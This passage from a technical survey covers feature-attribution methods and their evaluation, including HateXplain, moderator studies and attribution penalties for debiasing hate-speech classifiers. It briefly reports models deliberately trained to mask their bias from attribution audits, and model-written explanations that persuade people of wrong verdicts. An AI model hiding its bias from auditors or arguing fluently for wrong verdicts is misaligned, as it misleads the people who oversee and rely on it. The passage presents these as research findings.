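With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a sensitivity of 0.92. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and the researchers estimate that ten pixels of a watermark would require roughly 20,000. The impossibility theorem still applies to the attribution methods when the limit L is known, because it holds for models that obey that limit.

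The theorem has two clear exceptions. If the model is linear, the common methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the question is about an extremely small change, the gradient gives the correct answer, but complete and linear methods can still fail because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour at the distant reference.

A gradient does not show how small a change to the input must be for the gradient to predict its effect accurately. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines when an explanation reveals more about a model's other predictions than the explained prediction does alone. If we know only that the model is a differentiable function, the gradient at one input reveals nothing about its predictions on any finite random sample of other inputs, because even an almost straight line can have tiny wiggles that make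 its slope at one point arbitrary. The gradient becomes informative once there is a limit on how fast it can change between inputs. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. The proofs are for tabular data, but they suggest reporting how stable a model is around an input along with the map.

Some researchers no longer require completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for scoring the internal representations and weights of language models, is neither complete nor linear. It only compares scores with one another, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The theorem does not cover such methods, but it does not cover gradients or LIME either, and those did little better than chance on the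 images.

### When retraining changes the ranking

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider what happens to a ranking of features when a model is retrained. They ask for a ranking that is faithful to each trained model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to whether the scores add up.

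If retraining can reverse the order of two features, no ranking can be faithful and stable and also order every pair of features. Suppose income matters more than debt in one trained model and less in another. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and debt first for the other, while a stable ranking must use the same order for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the order of income and debt undecided.

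The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that such reversals occur. Caraker and colleagues derive this assumption from symmetry, arguing that if two correlated features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference, chance decides which one the model relies on. Correlation alone is not enough to cause reversals. In loan data from Lending Club, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order remained stable because age contributed about three times as much.

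To find out how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. The models were gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. They ranked each model's features by the average size of their SHAP values over many examples. In 52 datasets, or 68 per cent, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10 per cent of the models.

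A dataset counts as unstable if three models out of 20 rank a single pair of features differently from the rest. Each SHAP ranking may still describe its own model correctly, so 68 per cent is not the share of rankings that are wrong. Datasets with more features have more pairs that can differ, and 93 per cent of those with 20 or more features were unstable, against 35 per cent of the others. The paper calls 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, but it gives the survey's statistical power as 60 per cent in one place and 32 per cent in another. It also misdescribes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that no method can have both completeness and linearity, although SHAP does.

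The survey did not include neural networks. In a separate experiment on breast cancer data, 87 per cent of feature pairs were unstable across 20 small networks. Only 11 per cent were unstable when SHAP was recomputed for one fixed network with different background samples, so most of the variation came from differences between the networks.

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average the scores over at least 25 models and report ties. This suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease. It is less useful to someone who wants to know why a particular classifier removed their comment, because the average describes models that had no part in that decision.

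### The randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the trained model at all. The researchers reasoned that a map which explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In one test, they replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. In another, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

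Randomising the network's layers changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, so these methods passed the test. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomised. It computes gradients but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network's layers, but the ranking of pixels by signed score lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as randomisation began. The outline stays visible because both methods multiply by the input, whatever the network computes. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency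 maps. A map that neatly traces the object is therefore weak evidence that the network used the object.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later questioned these tests in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a photograph with one centred object is a poor test case, since trained and random networks may both respond to that object. They put two small pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of classes. The Guided Backpropagation map of the trained network now marked only the espresso, while the map of a random network marked both pictures. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed before, now passed, as did the plain gradient, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

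Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that maps of random noise score very well, because the test rewards any difference between the maps before and after randomisation. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. When they covered parts of the image and measured the change in output, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

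None of these critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. But passing the test shows little, and failing it counts against a method only if the correct map should have changed.

### The dispute over attention

A similar dispute arose over attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often had no correlation with gradient-based scores. They also shuffled the weights, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and often got nearly the same prediction. They argued that if quite different weights can produce the same output, the original weights do not show why the model gave that output.

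Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion that year by removing words in order of attention weight. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they often had to remove many words before the classifier changed its decision, although the words with the highest weights usually mattered more than those with the lowest.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention explains a model's decision depends on what counts as an explanation. The existence of other possible weights does not show that the model's actual weights are meaningless. On some datasets, giving every word equal weight worked about as well as using the learned weights, so attention could explain little about the predictions there. They also transferred the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately.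 This network did better with the transferred weights than with weights it had learned itself, which suggests that the transferred weights held real information about the words. The artificial weights that gave similar predictions to the original model's did poorly on this test.

Most of these experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and had a single attention layer, whereas transformers have many. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone should use attention to find out which input words mattered when saliency methods exist for that purpose. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) was more favourable and found that attention could stand in for an explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) judged that neither side of the debate had conclusively proved its case.

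Retraining a model may also change how a map ranks its inputs. Caraker and colleagues trained the transformer DistilBERT five times to classify sentiment, each time with a different seed, and ranked the words in each neighbouring pair by the attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5 per cent of the pairs, including "not" and "bad". They treat this as preliminary evidence, because attention weights do not meet all the assumptions behind their theory.

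## Highlighted words as reasons for a hate-speech verdict

A saliency map that highlights "women" in the post "I hate women" doesn't show why the word mattered. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two possible reasons, which would produce the same highlight. The word may be necessary for the verdict, so that the classifier would not flag "I hate oranges". A good classifier should behave this way, because hate speech requires a target group. The word may instead be sufficient by itself, so that the classifier would also flag "I live with two women".

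A highlight also does not show how a word is used in the sentence. Someone who quotes an insult to reject it repeats its words, and a map that marks the insult does not show whether the rejection affected the classifier's verdict. The map describes only the classifier, and whether the word is a good reason for the verdict depends on the post and the platform's rules.

### HateXplain

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first hate-speech dataset in which people had marked the words on which they based their labels. It contains 20,148 English posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from the social network Gab. The researchers collected the posts using lists of abusive terms, so explicit slurs are common.

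Three crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority label was final. This gave 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts. The researchers set aside another 919 posts on which all three workers disagreed. For each hateful or offensive post, two or three people then highlighted the words that justified the label. These highlights, called human rationales, cover about 5.5 words on average, while the average post in the dataset has 23.

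Mathew and colleagues compared the models' highlights with the human ones using three overlap measures, which they treat as measures of plausibility. Suppose people marked the first five words of a post and the model marked the third to the seventh. Both marked three of the seven highlighted words, so the intersection over union (IOU) is 3/7, or 0.43. A match requires an IOU above 0.5, so this highlight counts as a miss. IOU F1 summarises these hits and misses over the dataset. Token F1 gives partial credit. Three of the model's five words are correct, and it found three of the five human words, so precision, recall and token F1 are all 0.6. The third measure, AUPRC, uses the model's scores for all the words instead of a fixed selection, and is highest when every word that people marked ranks above every word they did not.

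Two further measures, meant to test faithfulness, do not use the human rationales at all:

comprehensiveness = P(label | whole post) − P(label | post without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = P(label | whole post) − P(label | highlighted words alone)

Suppose the classifier gives a post a 0.90 probability of being hateful. The probability falls to 0.30 without the highlighted words and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Mathew and colleagues used the five highest-scoring words of each post, to match the average length of a human rationale.

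They tested ten combinations of a network and an explanation method, and different combinations scored best on the two kinds of measure. A recurrent network whose attention they had trained to match the human rationales came first on all three overlap measures, with a token F1 of 0.51, but its comprehensiveness of 0.28 was the second lowest. A version of BERT explained with LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.50, but the lowest IOU F1, 0.11. In one example, BERT's highlight included several of the words that people had marked in a hateful post, but BERT labelled the post "offensive".

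The faithfulness measures also have weaknesses. Mathew and colleagues concluded that LIME seemed more faithful than attention weights, and it usually did score better on the same network. But LIME selects words by removing others and recording the output, so the test partly repeats LIME's own procedure. Some sufficiency scores were negative, meaning the classifier was on average more confident in its label when given only the five words than when given the whole post. Lower scores count as better, even though a negative score shows that the rest of the post contained evidence against the label. A string of five disconnected words is also unlike anything in the training data, which may partly explain the classifier's output.

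In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to posts in Hindi, Telugu and English. They could not compute comprehensiveness or sufficiency for the language models they prompted, including GPT-4o, because the answers came without probabilities. For those models they reported only the overlap with people's highlights.

### How far annotators agree

Overlap scores assume that there is a correct highlighting to compare with. Krippendorff's α measures how far annotators agree beyond chance:

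α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement coefficient α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the HateXplain annotators' agreement as α = 0.42 for the labels and α = 0.49 for the rationales, which are the words they highlighted. Mathew and colleagues, who created the dataset, reported 0.46 for the labels and noted that this was much higher than in other hate-speech datasets. An α of 0.49 means that the annotators disagreed about the words roughly half as much as they would have by chance.

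With agreement this low, no single highlighting is the correct one. People can agree that a post is hateful but mark different words. Suppose a post says that a group are vermin and should be driven out. One annotator marks the group's name, another marks "vermin" and a third marks "driven out". A majority vote keeps none of these words, while the union of the three highlights keeps them all. A model that marks only "vermin" matches one annotator exactly, but its score depends on how the researcher combined the three highlights. A token F1 of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well each annotator would score against the others.

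Muscato and colleagues trained the same kind of model on annotators' rationales combined in different ways. Two versions had the same accuracy, 0.704, but their IOU F1 scores were 0.14 and 0.50. The version with the higher IOU F1 had lower comprehensiveness, 0.37 against 0.48. The researchers recommend keeping annotators' disagreement in the data, for instance by weighting each word by how many annotators marked it.

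Agreement can also be raised. In a Portuguese dataset that Muscato and colleagues used, two experts labelled comments about Brazilian politicians as offensive or not, with an α of 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the rationales. Rehman and colleagues at first found agreement of 61 to 80 per cent on the words. After extra guidance sessions, the annotators marked the posts again, and agreement was between 0.81 and 0.85 on kappa, another chance-corrected scale. This shows that people can learn a shared convention for marking words, though other conventions may also be reasonable.

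### Necessity and sufficiency

Balkır and colleagues replace the single importance score with two, necessity and sufficiency. A word is necessary for a verdict to the extent that changing the word changes the verdict. It is sufficient to the extent that the verdict stays the same when other words change.

The two toy classifiers from the previous section, which have the same Integrated Gradients map, show the difference. With a threshold of 1.5, the interacting classifier flags the comment only if both words are present, so each word is necessary but not sufficient. The additive classifier flags the comment if either word is present, so each word is sufficient but not necessary.

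For real text, Balkır and colleagues estimate the scores in three steps:

1. They blank out random sets of words. For the necessity of "women" the set always includes "women", and for its sufficiency it never does.
2. A language model fills the gaps with fluent phrases. The researchers had trained it only on harmless posts. A model trained on all posts might write something hateful around the word "Muslims", and the classifier would then be right to flag the result.
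3. The classifier judges the new texts. Necessity is roughly the share of texts in which the verdict changes, and sufficiency roughly the share in which it stays the same. Each word gets about 100 altered texts.

The researchers trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, using the label "hate" or the broader label "abuse". They then computed the scores for group identifiers, the words that name a social group, in short hateful sentences such as "I hate [group]". Separately, they counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same group. The results for "Muslims" were:

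| Training data and label | SHAP | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

For five of the six classifiers, the word "Muslims" was often sufficient for a hateful or abusive verdict, whatever the rest of the sentence said. "Women" was less often sufficient in five of the six, and those five flagged far fewer harmless sentences about women than about Muslims. The two abuse classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson data have almost the same SHAP score for "Muslims", but one flagged 78 per cent of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the other 22 per cent. Their sufficiency scores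 for the word are clearly different. LIME did worse than SHAP, giving "Muslims" an average score just below zero in the Davidson hate classifier, even though that classifier flagged 78 per cent of the harmless sentences about Muslims.

The Founta abuse classifier made a different error. It had the lowest necessity scores for both groups, which suggests that it reacted to abusive phrasing whatever the target. It flagged 37 per cent of the sentences that insulted objects, a category that includes "I really can't stand cauliflower".

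These results cover two groups and short sentences made from templates. Someone who already suspects that a classifier is biased against a particular word can test this more directly by running the classifier on harmless sentences that contain the word. Sufficiency scores are more useful for finding which words to suspect.

The two papers use "sufficiency" in nearly opposite senses. HateXplain measures it as a drop in probability, so a low value means that the highlighted words are enough for the verdict, whereas for Balkır and colleagues a high value means that a word is enough. HateXplain also deletes everything except the highlighted words and scores them together, while Balkır and colleagues replace the other words with harmless text and score each word separately. If a classifier's confidence were 0.90 for a whole post and 0.88 for "Muslims" alone, highlighting just that word would have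 a HateXplain sufficiency of 0.02, but the word's sufficiency on Balkır and colleagues' scale would probably be close to 1. HateXplain's comprehensiveness corresponds more closely to Balkır and colleagues' necessity, and high values of both have a similar meaning.

### Tagged words and professional moderators

Even a faithful highlight may be of no use to the person who has to decide about the post. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether explanations help professionals, with 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three conditions:

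- the post alone;
- the post with the text of the policy rule it was supposed to violate;
- the post with tagged spans, which are highlighted phrases labelled with their roles. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" is the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" is a dehumanising comparison.

The order of the conditions varied between moderators, and the researchers rotated the sets of posts so that each set appeared in every condition. Eighty per cent of the posts were hateful and had correct explanations, 10 per cent were harmless but presented as violations, and the remaining 10 per cent were hateful but had wrong explanations.

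The tagged spans reduced the average time of 18.14 seconds per post by 1.34 seconds (±0.32), or 7.4 per cent. The policy text made no measurable difference to speed (0.02 seconds, ±0.32). Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on the posts with wrong explanations. The researchers had not expected an improvement, because the moderators were already accurate and knew the policy well. They also note that the reference labels came from crowdworkers, whose judgement is arguably less reliable than the moderators' own.

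Individual results varied widely around the average. With tagged spans, 36 per cent of the moderators became significantly faster, 52 per cent did not change and 12 per cent became slower. All those who became slower had seen the tagged spans in their first block of posts, when they were still getting used to the material. In a survey afterwards, 84 per cent preferred the tagged spans, and 60 per cent said they had used them consistently, compared with 8 per cent for the policy text.

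This study does not show that saliency maps help moderators. People had written the tags for an existing dataset, and the researchers edited some of them to simulate errors. They used human tags because the best model for producing them had an F1 score of only 53 per cent, and frequent errors would have hidden any benefit of correct explanations. The tags also give each phrase's role, which a saliency map does not. No condition showed highlighting without role labels, so we cannot know how much of the 1.34 seconds is due to each. The tags describe the post rather than how a classifier works, so they would be equally useful if the classifier had flagged the post for a bad reason.

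### Highlights made by models

Studies that used actual input attribution have found less benefit. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) asked people to predict whether others would consider a post toxic, with advice from an unreliable classifier. Highlights made the task less mentally demanding but did not significantly change people's accuracy or how often they agreed with the classifier.

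Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, showed 283 crowdworkers twelve tweets that a classifier had labelled as anti-Asian hate. Half of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw LIME saliency maps, some saw counterfactuals (minimally edited tweets that the classifier no longer labelled as hate), and some saw no explanation. Average discomfort, on a scale from 6 to 30, rose by 1.7 points with saliency maps and by 3.4 points without an explanation. The rise may have been smaller with saliency maps because people could look at a few highlighted words instead of taking in the whole tweet. Participants took longer with either kind of explanation than with none.

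Nguyen and colleagues report that accuracy was significantly higher with saliency maps than with counterfactuals, but not significantly higher than with no explanation. The first result is doubtful, because the printed averages are 47.6 and 46.5 per cent, and with the standard deviations given, this difference would be far from significant.

Highlights labelled with an intent have done better. For *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people online as moderators, who each judged about 63 posts. A model trained on tags from GPT-4o marked phrases that expressed an intent, such as a threat or derogation. The recruits were 79 per cent accurate with these tags, 67 per cent without highlights and 66 per cent with random intent tags, so highlighting alone did not help. The intent tags also slowed them down, from 27 to 33 seconds per post. Snapchat's moderators,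 by contrast, became faster with tags but no more accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that the professionals already knew what to look for. In both studies, the tags described the post and did not show what a classifier had relied on.

### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can also persuade people of a wrong verdict. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 write two explanations for each of 100 tweets from HateXplain, one of why the tweet was hateful and one of why it was not. In a survey, 2,400 people rated how hateful the tweets were from 1 to 5. Tweets labelled not hateful in the dataset averaged 3.16 without an explanation, 3.64 with an explanation of why they were hateful, and 2.73 with one of why they were not.

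Wang and colleagues report that explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20 per cent of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misjudged when its majority label differed from the one other people had given without an explanation. Each label came from only three raters, so some would have changed with a new group anyway. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence that the explanations influenced people. When both explanations appeared side by side, the averages hardly moved. The version with the fewest changed labels averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it did not scroll to the end.

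A written explanation can also be fluent when the verdict is wrong. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations written by Claude and by Llama-based models for a hate-speech detection system. Explanations of wrong verdicts got lower marks for content because they included irrelevant or incorrect details to justify the verdict, but their fluency remained acceptable.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied people who report illegal posts and must give reasons under European Union law. They divided 450 participants into three groups. In one, the AI suggested a single legal category with a short rationale. In another, it gave arguments for and against several categories. The third group worked without AI. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct category more often than those who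 saw a single suggestion. The single suggestion led to faster decisions when it was correct, but the reasons people wrote were no better, and sometimes worse, than those written without AI.

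## Using attributions to find and correct bias in hate-speech classifiers

If a classifier relies too heavily on the word "Muslim", its developers can try to train that reliance away. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) computed the attribution scores of group names during training and penalised the network when those scores were far from zero. Earlier researchers had also penalised attributions, but one of their methods took 30 times as long as ordinary training, even on small networks. Kennedy and colleagues' method took about four times as long as ordinary training for BERT. Later studies of hate speech build on their approach.

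### Overreaction to group identifiers

Hate speech is rare, so researchers gather training posts by searching for keywords or by going to sites where it is common. In such data, group identifiers like "black" or "gay" help predict the label, and a classifier can rely on them without learning which contexts make them hateful. Kennedy and colleagues first used posts from Gab to train a simple classifier that ignores word order. They then picked 25 group identifiers from the words it weighted most heavily.

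They then trained BERT on 24,353 Gab posts, 2,027 of them hateful, and ran it on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the 25 words. They assumed the articles were harmless, apart from quotations, but BERT flagged 22 per cent of them as hateful.

The simplest remedy is to delete the identifiers from every text, but this discards information that the classifier needs. The word "parasites" is harmless in a post about tapeworms and hateful in a post about Muslims. Without the group name, the classifier may be unable to tell the two posts apart.

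### Sampling and Occlusion

Plain occlusion measures what a group name contributes in one particular comment, including its interaction with the words around it. Sampling and Occlusion, or SOC, estimates what the name contributes across many plausible contexts. A language model replaces the neighbouring words several times over. For each version, software measures how far the score falls when it masks the group name, and it then averages the results:

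φ(w) = average over sampled contexts of [ s(x̂) − s(x̂ without w) ]

Here x̂ is the comment with new words around w, and s is the "hateful" score minus the "not hateful" score. Kennedy and colleagues took 20 samples when they inspected a finished model, but only 5 during training, to save time. They added the scores to the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss + α Σ φ(w)²

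The sum covers the group identifiers in the post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring the scores penalizes negative ones as much as positive ones.

The interacting toy classifier, s = 0.5g + d + 3gd, and the additive one, s = 2g + 2.5d, show why the sampling matters. Suppose a hateful comment contains a group name and a derogatory word, and one in ten sampled contexts contains a derogatory word. In the interacting classifier, the SOC score of the group name is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

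| Group name in the hateful comment | Interacting classifier | Additive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion score | 3.5 | 2 |
| SOC score | 0.8 | 2 |
| Penalty on the occlusion score, α = 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| Penalty on the SOC score, α = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

For this comment, the occlusion penalty is three times as large for the interacting classifier as for the additive one, even though only the interacting classifier treats neutral comments correctly. The SOC penalty falls almost entirely on the additive classifier. Kennedy and colleagues explain their results similarly, arguing that a penalty on SOC scores still lets the network use a group name in combination with its context.

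### Results on Gab

The table gives averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations. Recall is the share of hateful Gab posts that the classifier found, and the last column is the share of news articles it correctly classified as not hateful.

| Method | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | Accuracy on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 66.8 ± 7.0 | 77.8 ± 4.8 |
| Identifiers deleted | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 60.1 ± 6.6 | 89.8 ± 3.8 |
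| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 69.7 ± 3.6 | 89.4 ± 4.3 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 69.0 ± 3.0 | 83.2 ± 5.0 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 69.4 ± 3.8 | 90.1 ± 2.6 |

With α = 0.1, both F1 and accuracy on news rose, but the 1.6-point gain in F1 is too small, given the spread between runs, to show that the penalty improves detection. The strong penalty had a clearer effect, cutting false alarms on news from 22 to 10 per cent while F1 fell by only 1.2 points. But precision on Gab fell from 69.9 to 64.3, so a larger share of the posts the classifier flagged there were harmless.

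Deleting the identifiers kept the news articles from being wrongly flagged as hate speech just as well as the strong penalty did, but the classifier missed more hateful posts. Of the 372 hateful posts in the Gab test set, it missed an average of about 149 per run with deletion and 114 with the penalty.

The penalty also changed which words had the highest average SOC scores. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places and "islam" by 882, while "infection" and "poisoned" rose into the top twenty. Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned more from the language around the identifiers. That is plausible for "infection", but less clearly so for "stayed", "alive" and "ought", which also entered the top twenty.

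The news articles contain the same 25 words that the penalty covers, so the test does not show whether people from unlisted groups, such as Hindus, benefit. The penalty did not consistently help classifiers trained on one website perform better on another. Kennedy and colleagues also used sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. With α = 1, F1 fell from 42.8 to 39.2 for classifiers trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, but rose from 53.8 to 56.8 for classifiers trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab.

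Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments, starting from the original code. Their scores on Gab were all lower than the original ones, but the weak SOC penalty again helped, raising F1 from 60.1 to 64.2 and accuracy on news from 70.5 to 74.6. They say they could not confirm the gain in recall over deletion, but they report recall of 66.2 with the penalty and 56.0 with deletion, which supports the original claim.

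For the classifier trained on Stormfront, Purohit and colleagues found that accuracy on news fell slightly under the strong penalty, from 91.9 to 90.9, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had reported a rise from 92.3 to 95.4. The penalty may help mainly when a classifier is already badly oversensitive, as the one trained on Gab was.

### Finding biased verdicts

Kennedy and colleagues tested one attribution method and its simpler variant. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared 16 variants of several methods, including attention, gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP. They applied these to BERT, the similar RoBERTa, and three small language models prompted to classify comments as toxic or not. The comments named a race, gender or religion but contained no slurs against the group.

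To measure bias without attributions, they swapped the group named in each comment and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original verdict moved:

individual unfairness = | P(verdict | original) − average P(verdict | other groups) |

Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 0.80 probability of being toxic. The probability falls to 0.50 when "Christians" replaces "Muslims", and to 0.60 when "Jews" does. The average for the other groups is 0.55, so the individual unfairness is 0.25, or 25 points on the 0-to-100 scale that Wang and colleagues use.

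They then checked whether comments with a high attribution score for the group name also had high unfairness. The table shows some of the correlations for comments about race.

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient × input, size | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
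| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

"Size" and "mean" are two ways of combining the scores for the entries of a word's vector into one score for the word. If two entries score 3 and −3, their mean is 0, but their size, √(3² + 3²), is about 4.2. Size usually worked better, perhaps because it doesn't depend on the scores' signs, and a swap counts as equally unfair whether it makes a comment look more or less toxic.

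For BERT, the best methods can produce a shortlist of suspect verdicts. For Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only a tenth of the variation in unfairness. Occlusion's success on BERT is also unsurprising, because masking a group name is similar to swapping it. Anyone with a full list of group names can swap them directly. Attributions are more useful when the list is incomplete, and here the results are encouraging. When Wang and colleagues looked only at the scores of five pronouns, instead of 222 words for each gender, the methods detected gender bias almost as well.

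Scoring well on the usual faithfulness tests did not make a method better at finding bias. For BERT, the mean version of Integrated Gradients had higher comprehensiveness than the size version (10.7 against 4.8) but a lower correlation with unfairness (0.45 against 0.57). Comprehensiveness depends on the scores of all the words and on how removing words changes the prediction, while unfairness depends on how replacing one group name with another changes it.

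In a small study, people read 48 comments with saliency maps and rated how much each of the classifier's verdicts seemed to rest on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43 when the maps showed occlusion scores without signs, and at 0.34 with signs. The correlation was only 0.12 for the maps they found easiest to interpret, which used the magnitude version of gradient × input.

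### Choosing a fair model

A developer with several versions of a classifier may want to know which is the fairest. Wang and colleagues ranked seven versions of each BERT-type network, and four prompts for each language model, by the average attribution score of the group names. They compared this ranking with how unfair each one was on separate test comments.

No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness directly on a few hundred validation comments. For the prompted language models, the direct measurement ranked the versions perfectly. Attributions were also often slower. On Qwen3-4B, occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment.

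Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how a network's attributions behave, so a score of 0.2 for "black" may be high in one version of the network and ordinary in another. Comparing two comments within the same network avoids this problem, which would explain why attributions worked better for finding biased verdicts than for choosing between models.

### Penalising attributions without hiding the bias

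Like Kennedy and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers with attribution penalties. Dimanov and colleagues had earlier found that such training could harm both accuracy and fairness, but they chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy alone. Wang and colleagues chose the strength, α, by a combination of accuracy and fairness, and most of their penalties made the classifiers fairer on several measures with little loss of accuracy.

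Whether fairness improves depends on how it is measured. With a penalty based on Integrated Gradients, the share of toxic comments the classifier missed differed by 2.1 percentage points between comments about Black people and comments about white people, down from 8.9, while accuracy fell from 79.0 to 78.0 per cent. But the gaps between the two groups in overall accuracy and false-alarm rate grew from under 2 points to more than 3, even in the versions the researchers had selected to keep those gaps small.

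Other ways of reducing bias have the same difficulty. One method adds copies of the training comments with the groups swapped. For BERT and race, this cut average unfairness from 3.2 to 0.5 points but raised the gap in missed toxic comments from 10.0 to 18.5 points. When Wang and colleagues combined this method with a penalty on gradient × input, unfairness fell to 0.001. But they report only unfairness for the combined models, and a model that gave every comment the same score would have an unfairness of zero.

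A penalty might also hide a network's bias by lowering the attribution scores of group names while leaving the classifications just as unequal. Researchers have deliberately trained models to do this. Individual unfairness is measured from the classifications alone, so where it fell, the classifications had become more equal.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether attributions could reveal the remaining biased predictions. Occlusion and most of the size-based methods still could. Attention weights became much less informative, especially after a penalty on attention, and Integrated Gradients became somewhat less useful after gradient-based penalties. Auditors should therefore avoid relying on the attribution method that the developers used in training.

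### Language models as judges of bias

A language model can also judge whether a verdict was biased. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B review 4,000 verdicts by Qwen3-4B on comments about race. In one version, they asked the judge whether bias or stereotypes had influenced the verdict. In another, the judge named the five words that had most influenced the verdict, and they counted the verdict as biased if those words included a group name. For comparison, they flagged the half of the verdicts in which the group name had the largest gradient.

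| Method | Verdicts flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, asked directly | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked directly | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, naming five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, naming five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Size of the gradient | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

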